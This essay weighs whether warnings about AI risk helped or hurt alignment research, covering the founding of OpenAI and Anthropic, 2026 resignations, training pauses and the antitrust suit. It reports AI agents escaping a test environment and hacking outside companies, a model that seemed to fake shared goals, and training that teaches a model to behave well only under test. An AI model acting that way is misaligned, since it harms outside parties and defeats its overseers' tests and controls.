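Fear of advanced AI also helped create OpenAI, one of the companies that now build it. On 25 May 2015, Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection based largely on emails released through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

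OpenAI opened that December. The following year, Musk wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Two of his co-founders later recalled that he feared DeepMind's leader, Demis Hassabis, might create an "AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as people can.

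At the trial in April 2026, Musk traced OpenAI to an argument with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'," he said, according to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. Musk testified that Page used the word because Musk cared more about humans than about AI. Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its original mission, so he had reason to emphasise safety. Altman's 2015 email is better evidence because it predates the dispute.

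It is harder to connect this fear to particular warnings. Altman did not mention a book or an author in his email. A commenter on the *OpenAI Email Archives* writes that Altman and Musk had both read *Superintelligence* and had both met Bostrom in 2015. In February 2023, however, Altman wrote on Twitter that he thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few investors took AGI seriously, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

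Altman may have been teasing a critic, since Yudkowsky wanted companies to stop, but the remark about DeepMind has some support. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised. In 2010 few other events would have brought together people who wanted to build AGI and people rich enough to pay for it.

OpenAI is therefore a documented case of a warning leading people to build the technology it warned about. Altman accepted that advanced AI might be dangerous and did not believe that anyone could prevent its development. To someone who holds both beliefs, starting a company can seem more responsible than leaving the work to others. Altman was also a technology investor, so he might have started one without the warnings. OpenAI made an existing race more competitive. Google was already well ahead, and Musk testified that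 it had the money, the computers and the talent (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

A similar argument led to Anthropic. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had helped Open Philanthropy review the first safety proposals in 2015. He later led research at OpenAI, and in 2021 he and several colleagues left to start a company they hoped would take safety more seriously. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026, described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no competitor would act as responsibly. Anthropic, whose founders had been close to the first organised effort to fund solvers, has since built some of the world's most powerful AI systems.

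### Counting work that does both

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also employ many alignment researchers, and their teams have grown greatly since 2016, when DeepMind had three or four such researchers and OpenAI had about one. Researchers want large amounts of computing power and access to the strongest models, which few outsiders can study closely. The companies need alignment researchers because customers will not pay for an AI system that ignores what they ask. It is therefore hard to say whether a warning that helped create such a company was good or bad for solvers overall.

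Some research improves safety and makes AI more useful at the same time. Paul Christiano received one of the grants from Musk's gift. In 2017, he, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. The method contributed to alignment because it let people teach a goal they could recognise but not write down. OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT follow instructions, and ChatGPT's success led to heavy investment in capabilities research.

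A simple calculation shows what an overall verdict would require. Let a be the number of alignment researchers and T the number of years until AI becomes so powerful that the remedies must be ready. The work done in time is then

a × T researcher-years

Suppose, with invented numbers, that without warnings 100 researchers would have 30 years to work on the problem, or 3,000 researcher-years. Warnings triple the number of researchers but also create new companies that shorten the time. The total rises to 4,500 researcher-years if 15 years remain, but falls to 2,400 if only 8 remain. By this measure, warnings help if they leave more than 10 years and hurt if they leave less.

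A year of research on systems like today's is probably worth more than a year spent theorising about them in 2010, which counts in favour of the companies. But some work has to happen in sequence, so 300 people cannot always do in ten years what 100 could do in thirty. Head-counts and budgets show that a has grown, but we would also need to know T, and nobody knows T or how much OpenAI and Anthropic have shortened it.

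### The 2026 letter and resignations

Employees of AI companies gave many of the most prominent warnings of 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists several alarming events that preceded their letter. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June, the company called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies.

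A week later, employees published "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI replied that the world might one day need to pace AI's progress and that it hoped to help develop ways to do so.

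The letter asked for preparations for a restriction rather than more alignment research. It may still help people working on the problem by creating demand for related technical work, such as ways to check whether a company is training a larger model than it admits. It did not move anyone out of alignment research, since the signatories kept their jobs.

By contrast, when Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and accused them of "gambling with our lives", two senior safety researchers still at Anthropic publicly supported parts of his account (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

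Coxon wrote that he had spent three years on pretraining, in a post quoted in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a model, so it is mainly capabilities research. News reports called him an AI researcher, and some readers may have assumed that he worked on safety. He is leaving the industry altogether, according to *'They're playing with our lives'* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). The industry therefore lost a capabilities researcher rather than an alignment researcher, though Anthropic can presumably hire a replacement.

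Benton did work on safety at Anthropic. He left about a week before Coxon, so Coxon's resignation cannot have caused his decision, though it prompted him to write about it sooner. In Benton (2026), *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, he explains that he is joining METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. He will still work on AI safety, but he expects to spend his time helping outsiders see what the companies are doing. He believes governments will not restrain AI while the public cannot see its most advanced forms.

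In October Bengio asked other safety-minded employees to leave too. He argued that safety teams inside the companies were not slowing a dangerous race, and that their work sometimes conflicted with the aim of getting the next model ready to sell. He acknowledged that employees have a good reason to stay, since they have far more information and resources than outsiders.

Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025 to try to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote that it lacked time and "people like you", just after Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to it. This is probably the clearest recent case of a prominent person warning about a risk and also increasing the funds for a technical remedy, although Bengio's reputation as a scientist must have helped.

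Coefficient Giving is also trying to persuade company staff to leave by offering them money to start new safety organisations. It has approved $160 million for one called Resolution, which will do alignment research, and $10 million for an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The mathematicians would add to the number of people in the field, but an alignment researcher who leaves Anthropic to start a non-profit would not, unless the company hired a replacement. New organisations therefore make the field seem to be growing faster than it is.

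No one has published a count of how many people have followed Bengio's advice. If many alignment researchers have left, the companies might train their next models with fewer people able to notice problems. The departures would be more helpful to people working on the risk if capabilities researchers left, or if the alignment researchers who left got enough access to study the companies' models from outside.

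### Pauses and failed tests

OpenAI has paused some of its training twice this year, mostly because of accidents. In August, it announced a pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. Nolan reports that the first steps by OpenAI and Anthropic to pause training were partly a response to growing concern. But both companies were investigating specific incidents, and OpenAI began training a much more powerful model ten days after announcing its first pause.

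OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes changes that may matter for longer than a two-week pause, which adds little alignment research by itself. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and must review each one before employees, and later customers, can use it. In September it shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters.

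Strict release tests give alignment research a commercial value it did not have before. Suppose a new model would earn $1 billion a month and failing a test would delay it by four months. A team that could cut that delay to two months would be worth $2 billion to the company, far more than the Alignment Project's total funding. The test raises V in the investment rule, much as sulphur limits did for scrubber makers.

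The comparison also suggests a weakness. The old American sulphur rules gave inventors no reason to remove more than 90 per cent of the gas. Similarly, a company that must pass an alignment test will pay for whatever makes its model pass, which could be a real improvement or training that teaches the model to behave well only when it appears to be under test. OpenAI also sets its own standards and could relax them if a competitor gained ground.

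### The antitrust suit

On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They claim the companies made an illegal agreement that would give subscribers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

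The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation. Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and written that it would help if the US government mediated talks between competitors, or at least enabled them. Benton likewise listed legal cover among the things missing from efforts to slow the race.

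The suit has not stopped any alignment research so far, but it could make company lawyers nervous about all cooperation on safety, including work that doesn't slow AI development. AI companies could gain from sharing what they learn about models that deceive their developers or escape from tests, as CFC manufacturers did from sharing toxicity results. But a treaty supported the chemical companies' cooperation, whereas the AI companies have only public statements by their chief executives. The complaint also cites "Pacing the Frontier" as an early sign of coordination, and this may make employees more cautious about signing the next letter.

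## The dispute over AI risk advocacy and alignment research

People who want AI to be safe disagree about whether public campaigns help alignment researchers. Some fear that campaigning will drive able researchers away, while others think governments' lack of concern is now a bigger obstacle than any technical problem. They also disagree about timing, since the public may stop listening to warnings that come years before the danger. These arguments all depend on how people respond to alarm, and the history of famine, ozone and acid rain provides a partial test.

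### Hackers and environmentalists

In 2023, during a debate over calls to pause AI development, Richard Ngo wrote a post on an online forum describing two possible futures for the AI safety community. Ngo worked at OpenAI at the time, and made this more prominent in the post after a reader asked him to. According to the podcast Manifold, he was on the company's governance team and has since resigned.

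He hoped the safety community would come to know more about the latest AI systems than anyone else. The best young machine-learning researchers would join because they enjoyed talking about the models, much as early computer hackers sought one another out. They would experiment constantly, which would improve their alignment research. When the public eventually demanded regulation, governments could hire people who understood the technology.

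He feared the community would come to resemble the environmental movement, reaching more people but alienating many of the experts. Campaigners would exaggerate the dangers of existing models and treat despair as a sign of seriousness. They would obstruct useful alignment research because it might also make AI more powerful, just as some environmentalists oppose nuclear power and geoengineering. Nobody would intend to slow alignment down, but researchers would struggle to get access to the models they need to study.

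Ngo admitted that he had exaggerated both futures. He thought public advocacy for strong rules could be valuable and asked campaigners to avoid its side effects. His worry is justified only if campaigning drives away capable researchers or turns campaigners against technical solutions.

Recruitment figures show little sign that researchers are staying away from the field. Applications to MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. The number of full-time technical safety researchers also roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, when warnings were prominent. Better AI and better pay probably explain much of this growth, and the figures don't measure how many excellent researchers were put off by campaigners. But if campaigning does repel people, other factors have attracted more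 people than it has repelled.

Many academics distrusted alignment research for other reasons. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to the feeling that someone is "trying to recruit you to their religion". Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes a small community whose members share funders, offices and friends and often publish on their own forums. Academics who specialize in language processing complain that newcomers from this community reinvent existing methods. Ngo's preferred future might make this worse, because enthusiasts who mostly talk to one another can easily mistake agreement for evidence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) argues that the field may only be able to achieve its goals with broader support.

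Ngo's fear that campaigners will oppose remedies has more historical support. Environmental and Indigenous groups stopped Harvard's geoengineering experiment, for example. But the NRDC, also an environmental group, sued the American government over CFCs and so helped create a market for substitutes. Campaigners seem to turn against a remedy when they think it will prolong or worsen the danger. Hardly anyone thought developing a new refrigerant would encourage companies to make more CFCs. Alignment research is closer to geoengineering in this respect, because a method that helps people control AI can also help companies sell it.

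Ngo gave the example of a critic who said interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, might help companies "safety-wash" their products by making them look safer than they are. Others in the discussion replied that it depended on whether the charge was true. A company might do enough safety research to reassure customers but not enough to make its product safe.

Companies have also obstructed some research. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this influenced which projects researchers were willing to start. This is one anonymous account, but it suggests that wariness of company research can be reasonable. That wariness would become harmful if campaigners rejected a useful method simply because a company had paid for it.

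### What environmental campaigns bought

Another participant in the debate reversed Ngo's scenarios. The researchers might make slow progress on a few technical topics while attracting talent to capabilities research. A broad movement, by contrast, might win new laws and international agreements and direct hundreds of billions of dollars to solutions, as environmentalists had done with clean technology.

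Ngo agreed that climate activists had done well at getting money for renewable energy. But he thought alignment was harder to speed up, because success was harder to measure, lack of money was less of an obstacle, and the problem was changing much faster.

Ngo's point about money still seems right, because the field is short of people and extra money might mostly raise salaries. But the history of CFCs suggests that campaigns can also help by securing rules that create a market. The rise in patents that Dugoua found after the Montreal Protocol came from the prospect of customers, not from research grants. Ngo's objection is therefore stronger against campaigning for research funds than against campaigning for rules. To create a similar market for alignment, however, a rule would have to define an aligned system.

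### Measures that nobody has to take

In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie (2026) argues that AI companies are neglecting precautions they already know about. Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs officials about AI risk, and acknowledges that this gives him an interest in the conclusion. When SaferAI rated companies' risk management in 2024, Anthropic scored highest, at 35 per cent. A company that adopted every good practice already in use somewhere in the industry would have scored 59 per cent.

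Segerie also quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who says that about 40 measures, none of them especially hard, would remove much of the problem. A commenter recalled that Shlegeris was talking about AI of roughly human ability, not superintelligence, and Segerie agrees that nobody reliably knows how to align a superintelligence.

The ozone and acid rain cases support the argument that companies leave known remedies unused. DuPont shelved its CFC substitutes, and West Germany had to order existing power stations to fit scrubbers. Those remedies removed the cause of the harm, whereas many of the measures Segerie wants, such as outside testing and incident reports, help people find problems but do not fix them. A government could require these measures now, but it cannot require an alignment method that nobody has invented. Another commenter worried that today's tests would not work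 on future systems that keep learning after release. Segerie replied that testing is also how researchers would discover that current methods had begun to fail, and that companies are reluctant to produce such evidence unless the law makes them.

Segerie thinks governments have not acted because most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. At least a third of those he has met at international forums did not know that serious people were worried. He searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found the word "takeover" in only one. A commenter who had an AI model read the submissions for meaning found that 108 of them, or 7 per cent, discussed loss of control or similar dangers. Segerie then reread some of them and found that only about ten discussed dangers on the scale of extinction or humanity losing its power over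 the future.

These figures show that few people raise the subject, but not that more conversations would lead to action. Some officials have heard the argument and rejected it. Segerie wrote before OpenAI revealed in July that its agents had escaped a test environment, so more officials have probably heard about the danger since then.

Lawmakers sometimes respond to direct approaches. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) says the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in just over a year, and that 112 now support its campaign for binding regulation. Those who agreed to a briefing may have been more sympathetic than their colleagues, and a statement of support is easier for a politician to give than a difficult vote. Segerie doesn't expect much from single meetings. He cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations changed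 attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and concludes that policymakers need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people.

### Researchers per advocate

Segerie wants more people to work in advocacy. He cites a 2025 estimate by Jason Green-Lowe, of the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, that the United States had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time AI governance researchers and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Green-Lowe argued that policy research affects the world mainly by making advocates more effective, so a field with few advocates gets little benefit from more research.

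A simple model shows what would justify the present ratio. Let A be the number of advocates and R the number of researchers, and suppose their combined effect is

A × Rᵏ

where k measures how much research adds to each advocate's work. If the total number of people is fixed, the effect is greatest when R/A = k. A ratio of 3.6 is therefore ideal only if k is 3.6, in which case doubling the number of researchers would make each advocate about 12 times as effective. That is hard to believe. If doubling the researchers merely made each advocate twice as effective, k would be 1 and the best ratio would be one to one, the minimum Segerie recommends.

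The model assumes that anyone can do either job and that research is useful only for helping advocates. Policy researchers may also stop campaigners from asking for the wrong law, which could be worth more than making campaigners persuasive.

Green-Lowe deliberately excluded technical alignment researchers from his estimate. It is therefore an argument for turning some policy researchers into advocates, and does not address whether alignment researchers should leave their work. Segerie's summary obscures this by applying the ratio to "US AI safety" as a whole.

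### Awareness without a plan

Ngo later argued that early warnings about AI backfired because people who became worried had little useful to do. Some of them started AI companies.

Ngo calls this kind of backfiring "pessimization". *"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure*, a reply to Ngo, attributes it to a more ordinary mistake: advocates underestimated how many people would hear a distorted version of their message and remember only that AI would be huge. The founding of OpenAI fits both accounts, since Altman thought advanced AI was dangerous but also that nobody could stop it.

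Governments might react in the same way, by deciding that they need powerful AI before their rivals get it. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised", according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI. Commercial ambition could explain the investment even if nobody had warned about AI's risks. But Segerie noticed that after Anthropic revealed the hacking ability of its Mythos model this year, European officials pushed harder for technological independence and seemed to give safety even lower priority.

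Segerie replies that advocates now make specific requests, such as enforcing the European Union's AI rules. The biologists who warned about recombinant DNA also made specific requests, but NIH could enforce them because it paid for most of the research. No government has comparable leverage over every AI company. A government can also accept advocates' requests while still paying for faster AI development.

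### What companies would do anyway

Some people in the field argue for advocacy on economic grounds. AI companies already have reasons to pay for safety, because harmful products lead to lawsuits and lost customers. A company can therefore be expected to spend on safety until another dollar would earn more if it went into capabilities. If a charity pays for safety work the company would have funded anyway, the company can cut its own safety spending.

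Suppose a company wants 100 units of safety work and outsiders provide 20. The company then pays for 80, and the total is still 100. If a new law makes it want 150, the total rises by 50. On this view, outside money is most useful when it pays for work the company would never fund, such as research that will matter only for much more powerful systems, or when it changes what the company has to do.

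A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot* similarly argues that companies would probably have studied interpretability anyway because customers don't want a black box.

DuPont's pause in its search for CFC substitutes supports part of this argument, since commercial interest alone did not keep the work going. But outside research does not always replace a company's own. NIST's measurements of the properties of possible refrigerants made them cheaper to develop, which could lead companies to do more work of their own. AI companies might also adopt more safety measures if those were cheaper. Segerie complains that more than a year after researchers published one of the best methods for preventing misuse, there was no ready-made version, so each company's safety team had to build its own.

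Companies may also respond to better safety by taking more risks. *Notes on risk compensation* describes models in which the added risk cancels some, all or more than all of the benefit. For example, a company might accept a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident. If alignment researchers halve the risk of its next model, the company might instead release a more powerful one that brings the risk back to 2 per cent. A legal limit on the risk would prevent this only if it was stricter than the company's own limit or also restricted how powerful the model could be.

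Advocacy has a similar weakness, because companies can respond to growing advocacy by lobbying more. According to figures Segerie cites from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI in 2023, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society.

The economic argument can even be used against safety work. If visible accidents make governments act, preventing small accidents now may also prevent the regulation that would stop a large one later. This year some people in the field suggested that companies should not yet use certain methods of controlling AI, so that warning signs can appear while AI is still too weak to take over. They presented this as a simplified model with many uncertainties, but their suggestion resembles the hostility to useful work that Ngo predicted.

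It is also a bad bet, because accidents hurt people and nobody knows in advance which ones will stay small. Governments may not draw the intended lesson, as the fall in nuclear investment after Chernobyl suggests.

### Too early, or too often

In 2023, when leading scientists and politicians had begun to discuss extinction from AI, some people who shared their concern worried that the campaign had succeeded too soon. If dangerous AI was still decades away, the public would see only ordinary benefits and harms for years. By 2028 the warnings might look foolish, just as the real danger approached. People with this worry wanted advocates to stress that nobody knew the timing and to work with those concerned about AI's present harms.

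Others replied that AI would keep doing impressive things, so nobody would think the subject had been a fad. Both sides were partly right. Attention to extreme risks did fade, and less than two years after the extinction statement, delegates in Paris heard existential risk dismissed as science fiction. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, which introduces a podcast episode, says people moved on and began using AI to plan children's parties. But alarm returned in 2026, after AI had become much more capable and AI agents had caused real incidents.

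The first wave of concern therefore faded without preventing a second, although the fading may have wasted time. Past cases also make it hard to say that 2023 was too early. Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper, and the United States passed its acid rain law 16 years after Likens and Bormann's warning. According to a 2026 interview summary by Reed, one alignment researcher thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, though it could also take 10 to 20. If the shorter estimate is right, a campaign that began in 2023 started late compared with those cases.

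Critics most often compare AI risk advocates to Paul Ehrlich. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) quotes his prediction that "sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come" and calls Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly clueless and obstinate. In September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) compared Coxon's warning to Ehrlich's forecast that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve.

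Ehrlich's failed predictions are a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain of disaster, and Yudkowsky's statements can sound equally certain. But they are poor evidence about AI. The editorial lists only forecasts that failed or that it rejects, and leaves out warnings such as Molina and Rowland's. It also misstates Coxon's claim that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" as a claim that AI can kill us all.

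Someone who warns that a catastrophe "could" happen should lose less credibility if it doesn't than someone who warns that it "will". Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe this decade at 10 per cent, another puts it at zero, and a listener thinks each is equally likely to be right. If the decade passes safely, the listener should still give the first expert a 47 per cent chance of being right, down from 50. That is a much smaller loss than in the earlier example of a scientist whose forecasts usually came true. Because a safe decade changes the listener's view so little, a modest probability is hard to discredit and also hard to test.

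Defenders of AI warnings also say that critics who accuse them of crying wolf seldom name a specific failed forecast. They point out that asking for precautions is different from predicting disaster without them. The distinction is sound, but it may not protect their reputation. Some campaigners have proposed strict rules for models that now look harmless, and most people will not check whether those campaigners also predicted disaster. One defender accepts that the charge of crying wolf will be fair if no AI capable of disempowering humanity appears within about ten years.

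Some critics of AI companies make the same accusation. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for a British campaign against AI harms, argues that industry warnings of extinction are advertising and leave the public unsure what to believe. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, says constant focus on the end of the world has made matters worse, though he welcomes what Coxon revealed about opinion inside the companies. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments give little support to the idea that such warnings distract the public from present harms, but did not test whether people lose trust over several years.

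Warnings that seem exaggerated could hurt trust in alignment researchers more than they hurt trust in plant breeders. Ehrlich's mistakes did not discredit Borlaug's wheat, because the two men did different jobs and farmers could see the harvest. Evan Hubinger, however, both leads alignment research at Anthropic and publicly estimates the chance of extinction. If the public decides he exaggerated the risk, it may also distrust his research.

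Segerie suggests that safety researchers publish specific predictions in advance, so that they get credit when they are right. This would also help outsiders notice when they are wrong. He thinks publishing predictions matters because even strong evidence needs preparation to have an effect. Many people in the field had expected that development would halt if an AI was caught pretending to share its developers' goals. When Anthropic published an experiment showing something like this, experts began arguing about whether it counted. The ozone hole had more effect partly because Congress had already legally required the EPA to act.

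### Where the comparison with CFCs breaks down

DuPont could stop selling a CFC and sell its customers a substitute, whereas an AI company that succeeds at alignment usually sells the same kind of product in a safer and more useful form. This gives the AI company a stronger reason to work on everyday reliability than DuPont had to work on substitutes in 1981. But while customers notice when a chatbot ignores their instructions, they cannot tell whether a more powerful successor would deceive its developers. The market therefore gives companies much less reason to work on the part of alignment that worries people who warn about extinction than on the part customers notice.

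Chemists also knew what a successful substitute had to do. They could count its chlorine atoms, measure how long it lasted in the air and test whether it was poisonous. Power station operators could measure the sulphur leaving their chimneys. Alignment has no equivalent test that experts agree on. *Why even experts don't know what to do about AI risk* says the field has no established paradigm, which makes it hard to predict which work will matter. The researcher in Reed's summary thinks companies' plans might work, but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working as systems go from human-level to superhuman.

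Without a test, regulators cannot set a limit and leave engineers to meet it. They can still require companies to allow outside inspections, report incidents or stop at a certain level of capability. Such rules may produce less invention than a sulphur limit did, because nobody can be sure which invention would satisfy them. New researchers may also help less than they would in chemistry, since it takes longer to find out that their ideas don't work.

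The hazard is also changing. CFC-12 was the same molecule in 1990 as in 1930, so chemists could spend years testing a replacement. AI companies release stronger models every few months, and a method that works on one may fail on the next. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. This makes a restriction more useful to solvers than it was in the ozone case, because a slowdown in AI could give alignment researchers time to study a system before it is out of date, as well as the customers that a limit on CFCs gave chemists.

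Many of the people trying to reduce AI risk work for the companies creating it, as DuPont's chemists did with CFCs. But most of the scientists who established the danger of CFCs worked for universities and governments, and anyone with the right instruments could measure the air. By contrast, only a company's own staff and the outsiders it admits can fully examine its unreleased AI models. Alignment researchers therefore depend on AI companies for the material they study and, in many cases, for permission to publish what they find.

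Governments also had time to correct their mistakes over ozone, and replaced their first target with a complete ban within five years. Dugoua's argument for starting with a weak but credible treaty depends on having this time. If the worst predictions about AI are right, the first serious failure could be permanent, and governments might never get the chance to strengthen a modest first rule. People who think failures will be gradual and reversible have much better reason to follow the ozone example.
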